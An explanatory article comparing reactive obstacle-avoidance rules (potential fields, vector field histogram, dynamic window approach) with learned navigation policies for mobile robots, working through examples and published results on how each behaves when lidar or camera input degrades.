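# Learned and reactive robot obstacle avoidance when sensors degrade

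## How reactive rules and learned policies turn sensor readings into motion

Obstacle avoidance software keeps a mobile robot, such as a delivery robot, drone or self-driving car, from hitting things on the way to its goal. Many times a second, it takes the latest sensor readings and issues a motion command, usually a forward speed and a rate of turn. The two main ways to produce that command are reactive rules and learned policies. A reactive rule is a hand-written formula that converts the current readings into a command without a map or a long-range plan. A learned policy is a neural network that a training program has tuned to choose commands. Roboticists call a learned policy "end-to-end" if it maps sensor readings directly to commands.

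A controller that works on clean data may not work when a sensor is dirty, dazzled or disconnected. Many roboticists hold that reactive rules stay predictable but leave robots stuck in clutter, while learned policies cope with clutter but fail abruptly when the readings go bad. Judging that claim requires knowing how each kind of controller uses sensor readings.

Most of the readings come from three types of sensor. A lidar sweeps a laser around and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits in each direction. *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tai, Paolo and Liu, 2017) used a scanner that covers 270° in steps of 0.33°, or roughly 800 distances per sweep. A depth camera returns an image in which every pixel holds a distance. An RGB camera returns a colour picture, so the software has to infer distance from appearance.

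### One scan through two controllers

Hunter and Enyioha (2026), in *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, ran both kinds of controller on the same simulated car, modelled on the small autonomous race cars of the F1TENTH series. Both read a 270° lidar scan and return a steering angle and a speed.

The reactive rule, follow-the-gap, steers the car toward the most open direction. In the simplified form that Hunter and Enyioha give, the program divides the scan into equal angular bins, averages the distances in each, and steers toward the centre of the bin with the largest average. The car drives at 1.5 m/s when the steering angle is above 10°, 3 m/s when it is between 5° and 10°, and 5 m/s when it is 5° or less.

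Suppose nine bins of 30° hold average distances, from far left to far right, of 0.8, 1.0, 1.7, 6.2, 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.7 m. The fourth bin is the most open and its centre lies 30° to the left, so the car steers 30° left at 1.5 m/s. If there is a pane of glass in the sixth bin, the laser passes through it and the scan shows the far wall at 9 m, so the car steers 30° right, into the glass. An engineer can work out both commands on paper before any robot encounters either scene, so the rule is predictable even when its command is wrong.

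The fuller version in the programming guide *Gap Detection* adds a safety bubble around the nearest lidar point. It sets every distance inside the bubble to zero, then looks for the longest run of nonzero distances.

The racing car's learned policy uses a neural network to compute the steering angle from the same scan and the car's current forward and turning speeds. Speed still comes from the three-step table. One version of the network also receives the rule's most open direction as a hint, so the approach is somewhere between a reactive rule and a learned policy, although Hunter and Enyioha call it end-to-end.

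Tai and colleagues built a purer learned policy. It takes ten distances from the front half of the scan, scaled to between 0 and 1, along with the distance and angle to the target and the robot's last two velocity commands. These 14 numbers pass through three layers of 512 units. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds an offset to each sum. The network then outputs two numbers, which the software scales to a forward speed of at most 0.5 m/s and a turning rate of at most 1 radian per second. The layer sizes imply about 534,000 weights and offsets. No single one represents a gap or a wall, and the only way to find out what the robot will do with a given scan is to run the network.

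Those weights come from one of two training methods, or both. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its commands match a teacher's. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, score each command by the squared error in speed plus 2 × (1 − cos e), where e is the error in heading. The heading term is 0 for a perfect heading, 2 for a heading 90° off, and 4 for the opposite direction. Hunter and Enyioha's network was trained to imitate recordings of a follow-the-gap driver, so its teacher was a reactive rule.

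In reinforcement learning, the network learns to drive without a teacher, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Training strengthens the behavior that leads to reward. In Tai and colleagues' version, the robot gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a fixed penalty for colliding. Otherwise, its reward is proportional to how much closer it has moved to the target since the last step. Training took 0.8 million steps and almost 20 hours. *Reinforced Imitation* (2018) first trains the network by imitation, then improves it with reinforcement learning. These methods are not specific to lidar. *PIC4rl-gym* (2022) trained some policies on lidar distances and others on depth images, and all of them output the same two velocities.

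### Reactive rules are not planners

The literature often uses "classical" for both reactive rules and planners, which are very different families of hand-written methods. A classical planner such as A\* searches over possible future paths and extends the most promising partial path until one reaches the goal. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a global planner finds a route on a coarse map, and a local planner turns the next stretch of it into motion and does most of the collision avoidance. Reactive rules work at that local level. *Evaluation of Local Planner-Based Stanley Control in Autonomous RC Car Racing Series* (2024) distinguishes reactive methods as those that skip mapping and planning and connect perception directly to control.

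The dynamic window approach is close to planning, but it still counts as a reactive rule because it looks only a short way ahead and has no long-range plan. It simulates a short arc for each speed the robot could reach within the next control interval and picks the arc with the best score.

Grouping reactive rules with search planners as "classical" methods can mislead readers. *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) compares "classical" methods with a learned policy in a field of rotating sprinklers. Its introduction uses that term for A\*, velocity obstacles (a rule that excludes speeds leading to a collision) and the dynamic window approach, but the only hand-written methods tested were searches. A\* was given the sprinklers' full future motion and took about 39 seconds on average to compute a path before the robot moved. A reactive rule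 must act much faster and without that information, so the A\* results are very little evidence of how one would have performed.

Learned policies are often as short-sighted as rules. *LEARN* (2025) describes a navigation policy that runs on board small flying robots. It lists dead ends, maze-like corridors and traps that require backtracking among the policy's weaknesses, because the policy has no global map and no memory. Robots get stuck at least partly for lack of these, whether they follow hand-written rules or learned policies.

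### How sensing degrades

Degraded sensing means input that is noisy, missing, late or wrong. Random noise scatters each reading around the true value. According to *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), strong illumination and stray infrared light corrupt the distances measured by infrared depth cameras. Simulated degradation tends to be harsher. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) adds random errors of up to 5 m to each lidar reading in a maze only 10 m across.

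Sensor loss is the extreme case, in which a sensor returns nothing or a constant value. A loose cable or mud on a lens can cause it, and a laser pointed at a camera might too. Wisniewski and colleagues had such an attack in mind when they turned every pixel black inside certain zones of their maze. They concede that a full blackout represents a plausible temporary failure but doesn't faithfully model a laser attack.

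Some obstacles never show up in the readings. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simulated robot with seven lidar beams 30° apart and notes that an obstacle can stand between two of them. At a distance of 2 m, neighbouring beams are about a metre apart, wide enough for a person. By comparison, the 0.33° spacing of Tai and colleagues' scanner leaves a gap of under 6 cm at 10 m. Lidar can also miss glass because the beam passes through it. Many scanners also do not cover the area behind the robot. Rana, Talbot and colleagues report in *Residual Reactive Navigation* (2019) that their robot, which had a forward-facing 180° scanner, sometimes reversed into a wall. The scan looks normal in all these cases, so no check on the readings alone would detect the problem.

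Readings arrive late when a sensor refreshes more slowly than the controller acts. If a spinning lidar completes ten sweeps a second and the controller issues 50 commands a second, five commands in a row rely on the same sweep. At its top speed of 5 m/s, the racing car travels half a metre in that time. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi simulated a fresh, noise-free scan for every command and left the slower refresh to future work, so their results do not include the effects of delay.

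### Readings unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is a reading unlike those the policy was trained on. For example, when a camera goes black, its driver typically delivers an image full of zeros, which the network processes like any other image. The network has no separate signal for "no data" unless an engineer has added one.

A car with a two-pixel camera could be trained in a building where the floor is brighter than the walls. If L and R are the left and right pixel values, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), training might produce a steering angle of 40 × (L − R) + 4 degrees, positive to the left, where the 4 corrects for a camera mounted slightly askew. A frame with L = 0.7 and R = 0.5 gives 12° left, which is sensible. A black frame gives 4° left. The racing car's speed table counts 4° as driving straight, so the car would run at its top speed of 5 m/s in a gentle left curve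 until the blackout ended.

The same thing happens at the first layer of larger networks. A black frame is all zeros, so the image weights contribute nothing, and only the offsets and the other inputs, such as the direction to the goal, still affect the command. Training adds up errors or rewards over the situations it sampled. If none of them included a black frame, the total doesn't depend on how the network responds to one, so training does nothing to make that response a good one.

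The effect of a zero also depends on how the readings are encoded. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi convert a range of r metres into 1 − r/8, so that 0 stands for free space and 1 for contact. A fault that sets the raw range to zero gives their network the value for contact, while one that sets the converted value to zero gives it the value for free space. In *Gap Detection* a zero always marks an obstacle. The same scanner failure could therefore make one robot stop and another speed up, whether they use rules or learned networks.

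Unfamiliar surroundings can produce inputs outside the training range even when every sensor works. Tai and colleagues trained a copy of their network in each of two simulated rooms, one with obstacles packed more closely around the start. In preliminary trials on the real robot, the copy from the more open room could not finish the navigation task, while the copy from the crowded room went on to complete a course through an office. Two training rooms are limited evidence, but the networks had the same structure and training method, so the difference between the rooms is the most likely cause of the different results.

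### Three ways for a run to end

Tests of obstacle avoidance usually count three outcomes. The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, the collision rate is the share that hit something, and the timeout rate is the share that do neither before time runs out. A robot that stands still never collides, so the collision rate alone can make a useless controller look safe.

In 100 runs with clean lidar, one of Wisniewski and colleagues' policies reached the goal 79 times and crashed 21 times. With noise zones 7 m wide, it reached the goal 26 times and crashed 24 times. The other half of the runs timed out, mostly because the robot stopped moving inside the noisy zones, so crash counts alone would understate the effect of noise.

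Mahzarnia and Jamshidi instead count collisions per run, and a run continues after contact, so their figures are not collision rates in the same sense, but they can mislead in the same way. When they replaced the familiar checkerboard surfaces with photorealistic ones, the success rate of a policy built on EfficientNet, a standard image-recognition network, fell from 85.2% to zero, while its collisions dropped from 8.3 to 4.9 per run. They therefore warn that collision counts need to be read alongside success rates.

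The training reward partly determines which kind of failure occurs. According to *SEA-Nav* (2026), a study of four-legged robots in clutter, high collision penalties often make reinforcement-learned policies too conservative. Wisniewski and colleagues penalize every step slightly to discourage standing still, and over a full run of 50 steps this adds up to exactly the penalty for a crash. Hand-written methods also time out. Derajić describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner that guards against the worst case finds no admissible way forward in a dense crowd.

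### The trade-off as its proponents state it

The adaptability-safety trade-off is the claim that the features that help a controller handle varied scenes also make its behaviour less predictable outside tested conditions. According to Rana and colleagues, reactive rules are generally deterministic and avoid obstacles competently in any setting, but they oscillate, take long paths and stall in local minima, places short of the goal where the rule offers no better move. They say learned policies navigate clutter efficiently but act in undesirable ways in states to which their training did not generalise. Iceland and colleagues contrast the guarantees of classical methods with the adaptability of learned ones, and *3D RL-DWA* (2026) justifies a hybrid design by pairing the "adaptability" of reinforcement learning with the "structured guidance" of the dynamic window approach.

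Reactive rules and learned policies may not divide so neatly. Both can be deterministic, since a network with fixed weights and no random sampling also returns the same command for the same input. The advantage of a rule is that an engineer can derive its command in advance. Robustness to bad readings doesn't clearly separate the two either. Hunter and Enyioha, who otherwise repeat the standard contrast, list sensitivity to sensor noise among the faults of the rules. In *3D RL-DWA*'s tests, every controller completed less of its path as noise increased, though at different rates.

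Rana and colleagues' evidence is also more about new places than broken sensors. Their end-to-end policy failed on both routes through a real office, while the potential-field rule, which steers by simulated attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles, completed both. The experiment did not degrade the lidar, so extending the result to noisy or dead sensors requires separate evidence.

There are three questions to check against the experiments. First, under which kinds of degraded sensing do learned policies fail, and is the failure abrupt, meaning out of proportion to the sensor information lost? Second, under which kinds do reactive rules fail? Third, does a controller that gets better at handling clutter have to get worse at handling bad readings? Only the third tests the trade-off, because both kinds of controller could fail often, in different ways, even if handling clutter better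 didn't make a controller handle bad readings worse.

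## Why potential-field rules get stuck in cluttered scenes

A potential-field rule treats the goal's attraction and the obstacles' repulsion as forces, adds them up, and moves the robot in the direction of the total. Oussama Khatib published the best-known version in 1985, and it spread quickly because a simple implementation takes little time to program and gives acceptable results at first. But potential-field rules fail in clutter in well-understood ways, even when every sensor reading is correct.

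### The two forces

In Khatib's version, the pull is proportional to the distance D between the robot and the goal:

attraction = k × D

An obstacle at distance ρ has no effect beyond an influence distance ρ₀. Inside that distance it pushes the robot away with

repulsion = η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) × 1/ρ²

The gains k and η set the strength of each force. The bracket makes the push start from zero at the edge of the influence zone, so the command doesn't jump there. The push then grows without limit as the robot approaches contact. Both forces are slopes of an energy-like surface called the "potential", so the robot moves like a ball rolling downhill, and local minima are the hollows in that surface.

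Suppose the goal is 5 m straight ahead and a wide wall crosses the path at 3 m. The attraction gain is 1, the repulsion gain is 4 and the influence distance is 2 m. The goal lies 2 m behind the wall, so D = ρ + 2, and the forces balance where

ρ + 2 = 4 × (1/ρ − 1/2) / ρ²

The solution is ρ ≈ 0.91 m, where both forces are about 2.9. The robot stops there, and the run ends as a timeout. Small movements forward or back don't free it. At 1 m from the wall, the attraction of 3 exceeds the repulsion of 2, so the robot moves forward. At 0.8 m, the repulsion of 4.7 exceeds the attraction of 2.8, so it backs away.

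Moving sideways doesn't free the robot either. A wide wall pushes it straight back, while the goal pulls it toward the line it started on. If something nudges the robot 0.5 m to the left, the goal pulls it right with a force of 0.5, and the wall doesn't oppose that pull. If the wall is 6 m wide and centred on the path, the robot has to move 3 m sideways to reach the end of it, against a pull that rises to 3.

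Changing the repulsion gain only changes where the robot stops. With a gain of 1 it stops 0.64 m from the wall, and with a gain of 16 it stops at 1.24 m. The wall's push is zero at the edge of its influence zone and unlimited at contact, so it must equal the pull toward the goal somewhere in between. A single pole slightly to one side of the path is much easier to avoid, because its push is partly sideways and moves the robot around it. This is partly why potential fields can work well in ordinary buildings, as they did in Rana and colleagues' office.

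### Four defects that Koren and Borenstein found

In the late 1980s, Yoram Koren and Johann Borenstein of the University of Michigan ran a potential-field rule on CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a ring of 24 ultrasonic sensors. Their 1991 paper, *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describes four defects that they considered inherent to the method. To make these experiments repeatable, they switched off the sensors and entered the obstacles into the robot's grid by hand, so sensor noise can't explain the failures.

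Their formula differs a little from Khatib's. The goal pulls the robot with constant strength, and each occupied grid cell pushes it away with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The robot steers in the direction of the total force.

The best-known defect is that the robot can get trapped. The wide wall above is a simple example, but a U-shaped obstacle or any other dead end can have the same effect. The formula has no term for the route behind or around an obstacle, so it can't favour a detour that first leads away from the goal. Koren and Borenstein first tried hand-written recovery rules, but these tended to produce poor paths, so they switched to calling a global planner whenever the robot got trapped.

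The rule can also keep a robot from passing between two close obstacles. When the robot faces the middle of a doorway, the sideways pushes from the two posts cancel, but the backward pushes add up. If each post pushes with a force of c/d², where d is its distance from the robot, the largest combined backward push is about 0.77c/g², where g is half the width of the gap. Halving the gap quadruples that push while the goal's pull stays the same, so the robot can turn away from a gap it would fit through. Borenstein and Koren (1991) report in *The Vector Field Histogram* that CARMEL, a robot 0.8 m wide, typically did well when obstacles were at least 1.8 m apart but sometimes would not go through a doorway.

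The other two defects are oscillations, one beside a single obstacle and one in narrow passages. Both arise because the push changes steeply with distance while the robot responds late. As the robot drifts toward a wall, the push rises sharply and the rule commands a turn. By the time the wheels have turned, the robot is closer still and the command is stronger, so it overshoots on the way out. For a robot travelling beside a long wall, Koren and Borenstein derive the stability condition

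1 − N × V × (τ + T) > 0

V is the robot's speed, T is the time between commands, and τ is the response time of the steering motor. N measures how sharply the commanded direction changes as the distance to the wall changes. If the wall's push follows an inverse-square law, N grows with the inverse cube of that distance, so a robot can be stable at one distance from a wall and unstable slightly closer. In one run, a break in the wall started the robot swinging.

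In a corridor, both walls push at once and the condition becomes

L³ > 4 × W² × V × (T + τ) × f

W is the robot's width and f is the ratio of repulsion to attraction. The force law implies that L is the distance from the centre line to each wall. CARMEL's values were W = 0.8 m, V = 0.8 m/s, T = 0.065 s, τ = 0.3 s and f = 0.8, so L must exceed 0.84 m and the corridor must be more than about 1.7 m wide. In the experiment, a wall that jutted into a narrow corridor set off oscillations that ended in a collision. A robot following a reactive rule can therefore crash, not just get stuck, even with perfect information about its surroundings.

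The same formula may explain why many researchers missed the problem. Koren and Borenstein complain that others worked in simulation or with slow robots, and cite one that moved at 0.4 feet per second, or about 0.12 m/s. At that speed CARMEL would need a corridor only 0.9 m wide, barely wider than the robot. If delay raised T from 0.065 to 0.2 s at full speed, the minimum width would grow from 1.7 to almost 1.9 m, so late readings can make a robot oscillate in a corridor where it used to drive straight.

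### The vector field histogram

Borenstein and Koren gave up on potential fields. They blamed the method's defects on adding up the forces, which reduces hundreds of data points to one direction and one magnitude. Their replacement, the vector field histogram, keeps obstacles in different directions separate until it has chosen where to steer.

The robot maintains a grid of 10 cm cells. Each ultrasonic reading raises the count in one cell, at the measured distance along the sensor's axis, so counts build up where real objects stand. A window of 33 × 33 cells moves with the robot. The program divides the window into 72 sectors of 5° and adds up the contributions of the cells in each:

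contribution = c² × (a − b × d)

Here c is the cell's count, d is its distance, and a and b are constants chosen so that the farthest cell contributes zero. Squaring the count gives a cell with five hits 25 times the weight of a cell with one, so a stray echo has little influence.

The program then smooths the totals across neighbouring sectors and finds "valleys", which are runs of sectors whose totals fall below a threshold. It picks the valley closest to the goal direction. If the valley is narrow, the robot steers for its middle. If the valley spans more than 90°, the robot steers 45° in from the border nearest the goal direction, which keeps it clear of the obstacle there. The robot slows down when obstacles lie ahead or when it has to turn sharply.

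This removes the doorway defect because the two posts form separate peaks with a valley between them, and their pushes are no longer added together. It also makes the steering smoother. Under the old rule, moving from 0.6 m to 0.5 m from an occupied cell raised that cell's push by more than 40%. Borenstein and Koren added a filter to smooth out such jumps, but it delayed the robot's response to new obstacles. The borders of a valley shift only slightly between readings, so the new method needs no filter and, according to Borenstein and Koren, does not oscillate in narrow corridors.

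CARMEL averaged 0.58 m/s through a field of thin poles about 1.4 m apart. Borenstein and Koren describe this as typical of "countless experiments", but they don't give success or collision rates, so we can't tell how often the method fails. Poles half an inch thick were too thin for the sensors to detect reliably at full speed.

The robot can still get trapped with the histogram method. If the program searches through 180° on one side of the goal direction without finding a valley, it suspends the method and calls a global planner, which supplies intermediate targets. The histogram method is a reactive rule even though it has a grid, because only the cells in the moving window affect the steering. Borenstein and Koren say it would work equally well if the robot discarded everything outside the window. The grid works as a short-term memory, which also protects the rule from single bad readings.

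### The dynamic window approach

In *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) based their method on the robot's dynamics, considering only pairs of forward speed v and turning rate ω that the motors can reach before the next command. If a robot is travelling at 0.5 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 0.5 m/s², and receives a command every 0.25 s, it can choose only speeds between 0.375 and 0.625 m/s. This range and the matching range of turning rates form the window.

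Each pair produces a short arc. The program discards any pair that is too fast for the robot to stop before the nearest obstacle on its arc, using the test

v ≤ √(2 × dist × b)

where dist is the distance to that obstacle and b is the braking deceleration. With an obstacle 0.2 m away and braking at 0.5 m/s², the limit is 0.45 m/s. An objective function scores the remaining pairs, and the robot carries out the best one. The software guide *Dynamic Window Approach* writes the function as

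G(v, ω) = α × heading(v, ω) + β × clearance(v, ω) + γ × velocity(v, ω)

The heading term rewards arcs that point the robot at the goal, the clearance term rewards distance from obstacles, and the velocity term rewards speed. Engineers usually set the weights α, β and γ by hand, though a learned policy can tune them. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) reports that the method drove the robot RHINO at up to 95 cm/s among people.

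The method avoids the doorway defect because it checks arcs one at a time. An arc between the posts stays available no matter how strongly they would repel the robot in a potential field, although a large clearance weight could still make the robot prefer another direction. Oscillation should also be less likely, since the window excludes commands that the motors can't carry out in time. RHINO's speed is consistent with reduced oscillation but isn't a measurement of it.

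The braking test depends on accurate distances. If the lidar beam passes through a pane of glass 1 m away and hits a wall at 9 m, the permitted speed in this example rises from 1 to 3 m/s. Random lidar noise also causes errors in the test.

The robot can also still get trapped, because the heading term penalises the start of any detour. Suppose heading has a weight of 0.8 and the other two terms have weights of 0.1, with each term scaled from 0 to 1. A robot has stopped facing a wide wall, with the goal directly on the other side. An arc that turns the robot 20° away lowers the heading score by 0.8 × 20/180, or about 0.09. Moving at a tenth of top speed adds 0.01 for velocity, so clearance would have to add nearly 0.08 of its possible 0.1 while the robot is still next to the wall. Standing still is likely to score higher. A larger clearance weight might get the robot moving, but the heading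 term would still favour turning back toward the wall.

Some newer rules assume the scene contains no traps. *Reactive Planning based Control for Mobile Robots in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) bends a straight reference path smoothly around each obstacle, without any search. The method assumes that every obstacle is convex, which rules out a U shape, and that the sensing radius exceeds the robot's size plus that of the largest obstacle. For the 6 m wall, the robot would have to sense more than 6 m in every direction.

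### A network that steers the rule away from traps

*Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (Meijer, Pantic and colleagues, 2024) keeps a hand-written rule for avoiding obstacles and adds a neural network to choose the direction of travel. The rule casts rays in all directions and assigns a separate push to each ray that hits something. It gives most weight to obstacles that are very close or that the robot is approaching, which makes it more selective than a plain potential field. Under this rule, the robot still stops where the pushes cancel the pull of the goal.

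The network predicts a direction from the ray distances and the goal's position, and a pull in that direction replaces the straight-line pull toward the goal. To train it, Meijer and colleagues generated 6,400 cluttered worlds and used each world's full map to calculate the shortest route around the obstacles. The network learned to predict the initial direction of that route from the rays alone. A second version adds a recurrent layer, which lets the network use information from earlier steps.

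These versions were tested in simulation, in a new random world and in 3D scans of two real homes, with 100 runs in each. The start and goal were at least 3 m apart, with no line of sight between them. The baseline for comparison was RRT\*, a classical planner that had the complete map.

| Success rate in Meijer and colleagues' tests | Rule alone | Rule + network without memory | Rule + recurrent network | RRT\* with full map |
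|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spheres and boxes | 75% | 88% | 91% | 98% |
| Home scan from SUN3D | 56% | 68% | 68% | 95% |
| Apartment scan from BundleFusion | 60% | 74% | 72% | 100% |

The networks helped in all three worlds, but the robot still failed in more than a quarter of the runs in scans of real homes. Memory did not always help. In one scene, the network without memory got stuck at a wall because both ways around it looked equally good, while the recurrent network got past. But in the scanned homes the recurrent network did no better overall, and Meijer and colleagues suspect that it had fitted the training worlds too closely. Local minima much larger than those in training could still trap it, so the robot can get stuck in an unfamiliar layout even when its sensor readings are perfect.

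Meijer and colleagues also multiplied each ray distance by a random factor. The recurrent version's success rate in the SUN3D home stayed at 68–69% when the factor's standard deviation was up to 30%. When the standard deviation was 40%, success dropped abruptly, to 40% for the recurrent version and from 68% to 33% for the version without memory. They note, however, that 30% is already far above the noise of modern distance sensors.

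Part of the explanation may be that large random factors sometimes turn a distance into zero or a negative number. With 1,024 rays, this would happen to about six rays per scan at 40% noise and to fewer than one at 30%. The hand-written rule treats a ray near zero as an obstacle touching the robot. The noise reached both the network and the rule, and Meijer and colleagues don't report a noise test of the rule alone, so the network may not have caused the failure.

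### A potential field that changes as the robot moves

Mengers and Brock (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise*, argue that most local minima come from fixed formulas for combining goals rather than from the difficulty of the task. Their adaptive potential field has no trained network. At each moment it ranks the forces by strength, follows the strongest, and keeps only the part of each weaker force that is perpendicular to the stronger ones. This lets the weaker forces add to the motion without cancelling it.

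When two strong forces point in nearly opposite directions, the robot temporarily moves at right angles to the stronger one, in the direction closest to its recent motion. In the 6 m wall example, this rule would send the robot along the wall, at roughly the distance where the robot stops under Khatib's version. It would continue until the forces no longer opposed each other, probably near the end of the wall. The condition for leaving this mode differs from the condition for entering it, so the robot doesn't immediately fall back into the trap.

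Mengers and Brock simulated 100 navigation problems, using five pairs of start and goal positions on each of 20 obstacle maps. The adaptive field solved all 100. Ordinary potential fields solved 55%, even with the best balance of attraction and repulsion. They then removed parts of the adaptive method to find out what made the difference. Following only the strongest force solved 67%, and adding all the forces solved 77%. Keeping the perpendicular projections but fixing the order of priority solved 49% to 94%, depending on the order.

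This is good evidence that a hand-written rule can escape many traps without a map or training. The technique is related to wall-following, an old recovery method, and often takes the robot on a longer path than necessary, which is why Koren and Borenstein abandoned such methods. Mengers and Brock expect some unusual layouts to trap it. The navigation tests used a simulated point moving in a plane, with no dead sensors, so they provide little evidence about how the method would cope with degraded sensing.

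### What determinism secures

A deterministic rule gives the same commands for the same readings, so an engineer can replay the recording of a crash or a stall, reproduce the failure, and trace it to a term in the formula. For a method with short-term memory, such as the vector field histogram, the recording must include the earlier readings that filled the grid.

Koren and Borenstein could repeat the corridor run with the same obstacles, and their stability condition shows what to change: drive more slowly, issue commands more often, or weaken the repulsion. An engineer can also replay a neural network's failure, but can't trace it to a single weight in the same way.

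Determinism can also keep a robot stuck, because nothing in the rule breaks a repeating pattern. Mengers and Brock saw this in another simulated task, where their method had to push a T-shaped block into position. With realistic noise, it succeeded from all 100 starting arrangements. Without noise, it got stuck in an endless loop in 2% or 7% of runs, depending on how it set its thresholds. Any small disturbance would have broken the loop.

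## Robots driven through zones of failed lidar and camera input

Reactive rules can leave a robot stuck even when every sensor reading is correct. Wisniewski and colleagues at Cranfield University built their 2024 maze benchmark, which has zones of noisy lidar and black camera images, to find out how learned policies behave when the readings are wrong. The benchmark shows how these policies fail, but not whether a reactive rule would have done better, because they tested only learned policies.

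### The maze and the algorithms

At the start of each run, the simulator places the robot and a square zone 3, 5 or 7 m wide at random positions in the 10 m maze, whose obstacles are fixed. The policy has ten simulated seconds, or 50 commands, to get the robot to the goal.

The lidar policies receive 20 distance readings spread evenly over 180°, the distance and direction to the goal, and the previous command. Inside a zone, noise affects all 20 readings, so the policy can't detect obstacles in the way, but the goal information stays exact.

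The camera policies receive only a colour image, in which a pink sphere half a metre wide marks the goal. A blackout hides both the goal and the obstacles. Camera policies take longer to train, so Wisniewski and colleagues simplified the task by fixing the goal at the centre of the maze.

They compared four reinforcement-learning algorithms:

- PPO gives each possible command a probability and shifts those probabilities, in small steps, toward commands that earned more reward than expected.
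- PPO-LSTM adds a memory layer that carries information from one step to the next.
- TD3 trains two extra networks to estimate how much reward a command will lead to, and relies on the lower estimate to avoid overconfidence.
- DreamerV3 learns a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen after each command, and uses the predictions to train its policy.

Each policy drove a set of 100 test runs five times. The lidar results cover only PPO and TD3, because PPO-LSTM never learned the lidar task and DreamerV3 had no advantage there.

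### Noisy lidar

TD3 trained on clean sensor input reached the goal in 87.2% of runs without a noise zone and in 51.4% of runs with a 7 m zone. PPO trained the same way fell further, from 83.0% to 35.2%.

TD3 lost 41% of its successes and PPO lost 58%. These losses are large but not clearly abrupt, since a 7 m zone can cover up to 49% of the floor and the noise inside it hides nearly everything the lidar would normally detect. Some robots that started and finished outside the zone also had to cross it, so the noise may have affected more than half of the runs.

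Wisniewski and colleagues then trained new policies in mazes with 3 m noise zones. This raised PPO's success rate with 7 m zones from 35.2% to 54.0%, but lowered it from 83.0% to 68.0% in mazes without noise. Across a mix of runs with 7 m zones and runs without noise, the noise-trained policy would succeed more often overall only if more than 44% of the runs had zones. It did not outperform the clean-trained policy with the 3 m zones it had trained on, but did with zones of 5 m and above.

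Noise training lowered TD3's success rate from 87.2% to 69.6% without noise, and also lowered it with every size of zone. Clean-trained TD3 was the best choice overall, since it came within three percentage points of noise-trained PPO with 7 m zones and was 19 points ahead without noise. The cause is unclear because the two algorithms also used different settings, such as batches of 16,384 lidar samples for TD3 and 256 for PPO. The five rounds of testing also don't measure how much retraining the same networks would change the results.

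Success rates hide the most important difference between the two PPO policies. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted the paths of 100 runs under each of four conditions:

| PPO policy and test maze | Reached goal | Crashed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, no noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean-trained, 7 m noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Trained with 3 m zones, no noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Trained with 3 m zones, 7 m noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

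With noise, the clean-trained policy succeeded 53 fewer times, and all but three of the lost successes became timeouts. The noise-trained policy succeeded 20 fewer times, and all 20 lost successes became crashes. It also crashed more often than the clean-trained policy when the lidar was working, which Wisniewski and colleagues attribute to riskier driving. They call this behaviour unacceptable where safety is critical, even though it produces a higher success rate.

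### A black camera

DreamerV3 did best with camera input. When trained without blackout zones, it reached the goal in 90.8% of runs without a zone and 73.2% of runs with a 3 m zone. Training with 3 m zones changed these rates to 86.4% and 80.6%. The same training lowered TD3's success rate by 6.4 points without a zone and raised it by 4.8 points with one. PPO improved with a zone and slipped only from 71.6% to 71.0% without one, while PPO-LSTM got worse in both conditions. With 5 and 7 m zones, all four policies trained without blackouts did much worse, and blackout training helped but didn't make any of them reliable.

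To isolate the effect of the blackout, Wisniewski and colleagues ran a second test without obstacles and fixed the zone around the goal, so that almost every robot had to cover the last stretch blind. Clean-trained PPO reached the goal in all 100 runs without a zone but in only 5 of 100 with a 3 m zone. The robots drove to the edge of the zone, the camera went black, and they stopped. The other three algorithms also failed in nearly every run, whatever the size of the zone.

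This failure was abrupt. The zone covered 9% of the floor, no obstacles stood in the way, and the goal was about 1.5 to 2 m from the edge. Before it lost sensor input, a robot heading for the pink sphere had enough information to finish the run. Repeating the last command would probably have been enough in most cases.

PPO couldn't do that because it has no memory. Its only input inside the zone is a black image that never changes, so the network keeps producing the same command, apart from any random variation the algorithm adds. A constant forward speed and turning rate move a robot in a circle. For example, 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second give a circle with a radius of 1 m. If the speed is close to zero, the robot stands still.

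The PPO policy trained with 3 m zones drove in circles inside the zone and reached the goal in 75 of 100 runs. Circling can bring a robot to the goal by chance, or take it out of the zone, where the camera works again and the robot can make another approach, but it would be dangerous among obstacles.

PPO-LSTM and DreamerV3 can both carry information about the goal into the zone, but their clean-trained versions failed like the others. Their training had not rewarded them for using that information when sensor input failed. After training with 3 m zones, DreamerV3 reached the goal in 87 of 100 runs, TD3 in 74, PPO in 71 and PPO-LSTM in 66. DreamerV3's lead may reflect better use of memory, but PPO-LSTM's last place shows that a memory layer doesn't guarantee any benefit.

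Too much blackout during training also kept policies from learning to navigate. PPO policies trained with 5 or 7 m blackout zones failed even in the empty maze with a working camera.

### Why one policy stops and another drives blind

Training with failed sensors encouraged blind driving because of how the reward was set. A policy receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing, and −1/50 for every other step, so standing still for all 50 steps adds up to the same penalty as a crash.

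The 100 plotted lidar runs with 7 m zones show the effect. Ignoring the step costs in runs that ended at the goal or in a crash, the average rewards are

stopping: (26 − 24 − 50) / 100 = −0.48

driving blind: (49 − 51) / 100 = −0.02

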